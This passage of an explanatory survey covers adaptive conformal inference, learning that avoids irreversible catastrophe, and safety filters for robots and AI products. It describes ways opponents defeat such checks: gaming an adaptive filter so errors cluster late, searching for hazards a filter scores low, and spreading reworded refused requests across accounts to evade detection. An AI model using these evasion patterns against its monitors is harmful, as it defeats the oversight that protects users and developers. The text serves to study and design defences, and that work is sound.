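Other methods need neither random selection nor exchangeable cases. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) modifies split conformal prediction by adjusting its margin of error after every outcome.

Their method keeps a working error level, which usually starts at the target error rate. At each step, it uses past prediction errors to choose a set of outcomes that should miss the next outcome with that probability. It then updates the level:

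new level = old level + γ × (target − error),

where γ is the step size and the error is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the level, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises the level slightly.

If the starting level is L, then for any sequence of outcomes, the average error over T steps differs from the target by at most

( max(L, 1 − L) + γ ) / (Tγ).

If L, the target and γ are all 0.01, the bound is 100/T, so the average can differ from the target by at most 0.1 after 1,000 steps and 0.001 after 100,000.

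To prove the bound, Gibbs and Candès use the fact that the level can never go far below 0 or above 1. Below 0, the prediction set contains every possible outcome, so the next step cannot be an error and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so an error is certain and the level falls. Adding up the updates gives

number of errors − target × T = (starting level − final level) / γ.

The right side stays bounded however long the sequence runs.

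The formula for the number of errors also shows that most of the allowed deviation from the target is toward too few errors. Starting from a level of 0.01, the total can exceed the target by at most two errors. The error rate over 1,000 steps can exceed the target by 0.1 only if the level is close to 1 when those steps begin.

An opponent can make every outcome easy to predict for 9,800 steps, which raises the level from 0.01 to 0.99. The opponent can then cause about 100 errors in a row, and the average error rate over all 9,900 steps will still be about 0.01.

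Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility with a target error rate of 10%. A version with a fixed level failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's error rate, averaged over two-year periods, stayed close to the target. The test included abrupt market changes, but not inputs chosen by an adversary to defeat the method.

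Jun and Ohn (2026) explain in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* that a small step size adapts slowly, whereas a large one can make coverage oscillate. Their variant recalculates past prediction errors whenever new data arrive. It produced intervals up to about 30% narrower than existing methods while keeping coverage close to the target.

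A developer could use this approach to limit harm by counting each harm event as an error and letting the level control how readily a filter blocks actions. The harm rate could then exceed the target by at most the same small allowance, whatever the opponent did. This holds only if blocking every action would prevent all harm and someone reports each harm event before the next step.

Feedback is often less complete. Yang and colleagues consider a learner that sees the true outcome only if its prediction set contained it, and otherwise learns only that the set was wrong. Their method chooses a threshold at random from a fixed list, favouring thresholds that have worked well. In their experiments, it controlled the error rate while keeping the sets reasonably small. Their theoretical bound is less convincing because one of its terms equals the excess error rate that the bound is supposed to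 limit.

### Why a long-run average does not prevent a catastrophe

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than ordinary coverage because it holds only on average over the data stream. A target of 0.01 allows about 1,000 errors in 100,000 steps. This may be acceptable if each error is an offensive reply, but if one error can destroy a chemical plant, adjusting the filter afterwards does not undo the damage.

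Lowering the target does not solve the problem, because the level keeps rising as long as no errors occur. An adaptive filter of this kind therefore becomes more permissive until an error occurs or it blocks nothing.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study learning when mistakes can be irreparable. They say that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that mistakes are recoverable and essentially rely on trying every kind of behaviour. Their measure is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, calculated as the product of the chances in each round. A 0.9999 chance in each of 10,000 rounds gives an overall chance of only 37%.

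Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm for cases where the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. The rate at which it asks questions and the gap between its performance and the mentor's both fall towards zero over time.

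*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to agents that also seek reward in environments where some mistakes are irreversible. It assumes that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when an action looks too risky. Its main guarantee holds for a fixed distribution of inputs, so it does not cover an adversary who changes the inputs in response to the agent.

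### What long-run protection costs on ordinary data

Protection against an opponent can make a method less accurate when there is no opponent. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) measure this loss of accuracy for i.i.d. data. They compare a method with an ideal one that knows the distribution and always has exactly the right error probability, and count the steps at which the outcome falls inside one method's prediction set but outside the other's.

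Even the ideal method makes slightly too many or too few errors by chance. With a target error rate of 10%, its error count over 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of 30. A rule that allowed a deviation of only five errors would often force the method to change its sets in response to chance alone.

Suppose the rule requires the average error to stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target. Gui and colleagues prove that if β is at most 1/2, the smallest possible disagreement with the ideal method grows like √T. This is no faster than without the rule, because learning the distribution already causes that much disagreement. If β is above 1/2, the smallest possible disagreement grows like T^β. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size corresponds to β = 1, so its disagreement grows in proportion to T.

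Gui and colleagues achieve the lowest growth rate by using split conformal prediction and overriding it only when necessary. If another error would break the rule, their method outputs the set of all possible outcomes. If there have been too few errors, it outputs an empty set to force one.

A developer who wants to limit harm has no reason to force errors. The result for unequal limits is more useful to such a developer, because the growth rate depends on the looser of the two limits. The developer can therefore set a tight limit on excess errors without worsening the growth rate by allowing a large shortfall.

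They also ran 500 simulations of 250,000 steps each. The overriding method stayed within its limits throughout, and its disagreement with the ideal method grew more slowly than that of adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps. For β = 1/2, the theoretical rates are √T and T^0.75 respectively, which differ by a factor of about 22 at 250,000 steps, ignoring constants.

### Safety filters that learn from their errors

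*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes ACoFi, a filter that takes over from a robot's normal controller when its next action looks unsafe. A neural network estimates how safe each action is, and ACoFi uses adaptive conformal inference to compare each estimate with an updated one after the next observation. If the earlier estimates were too optimistic, ACoFi requires a larger safety margin before it lets the normal controller act.

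They tested ACoFi on a simulated car that navigates around obstacles using camera images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Unsafe steps per run | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, target error rate 0.5 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, target error rate 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

ACoFi greatly reduced the number of unsafe steps, although the car reached slightly fewer goals than with the fixed threshold. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety estimate classifies it as unsafe, even if there is no collision. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft because it limits how often the filter's uncertainty estimate is wrong but does not rule out failures.

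*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how this self-comparison can fail. In a simulation, a car entered a slippery area and moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. ACoFi's measured error stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed. ACoFi compared two estimates from the same wrong model, so they could match while being wrong about the car.

Cao and Bansal instead compare the world model's prediction with what the robot observes next. Adaptive conformal inference uses recent prediction errors to set a radius around the next predicted state. The filter then treats the least safe state within that radius as the true one. In the slippery area, the prediction error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

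They also tested the method in 480 runs on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the arm received delayed camera images, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as their method. In a separate simulation with altered timing or delayed images, a competing filter called UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the arm stuck.

The theorem behind the method is much weaker than these results might suggest. With the settings for the real arm, it guarantees, with probability at least 75%, that the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most about 56% of the 150 steps in a ten-second run. Cao and Bansal state that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

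A filter's guarantee can also apply to each new hazard instead of to a long-run average. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calibrates a filter on actions known to be hazardous. With 99 such actions, the threshold could be the lowest danger score among them. A new hazard that is exchangeable with these 99 would then have at most a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold and getting through. An agent that searches for hazards with low scores breaks the exchangeability assumption.

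The filter may also refuse many safe actions, because it cannot distinguish situations that its compressed view of the camera image represents the same way. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar situations and actions. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions fall into groups that also contain a hazard, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least those 200 to block every recorded hazard. Of the three designs in their navigation task, a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels had the least overlap between safe and hazardous actions. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

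### Modelling the opponent

A Bayesian would object that worst-case methods treat every user as an attacker. If only 1% of users are attackers, it may be better to estimate which users they are and restrict only those. Suppose attackers are 100 times as likely as other users to send five rewordings of a refused request. After seeing this, the developer's probability that the user is an attacker rises from 1% to about 50%, which could justify sending the account to a human reviewer.

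However, an attacker who knows this model can send each rewording from a different account. Each account then looks ordinary, and its probability stays close to 1%. This is a form of misspecification that the attacker chooses deliberately.

The developer can add the new strategy to the model, but would then also need to include patient opponents, who behave normally for a million conversations before attacking. Past data cannot rule out these opponents, just as it cannot rule out theories that predict a sudden change, so a cautious bound is again close to the worst case.

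The developer can still use the model to decide where to look. For example, the verifier could review each conversation from a suspicious account with 50% probability and every other conversation with 1% probability. If the model is good, the audit will find attackers sooner. If an opponent has learned to fool the model, every conversation still has at least a 1% chance of review, so the audit has at least a 95% chance of catching at least one of the first 299 harm events.
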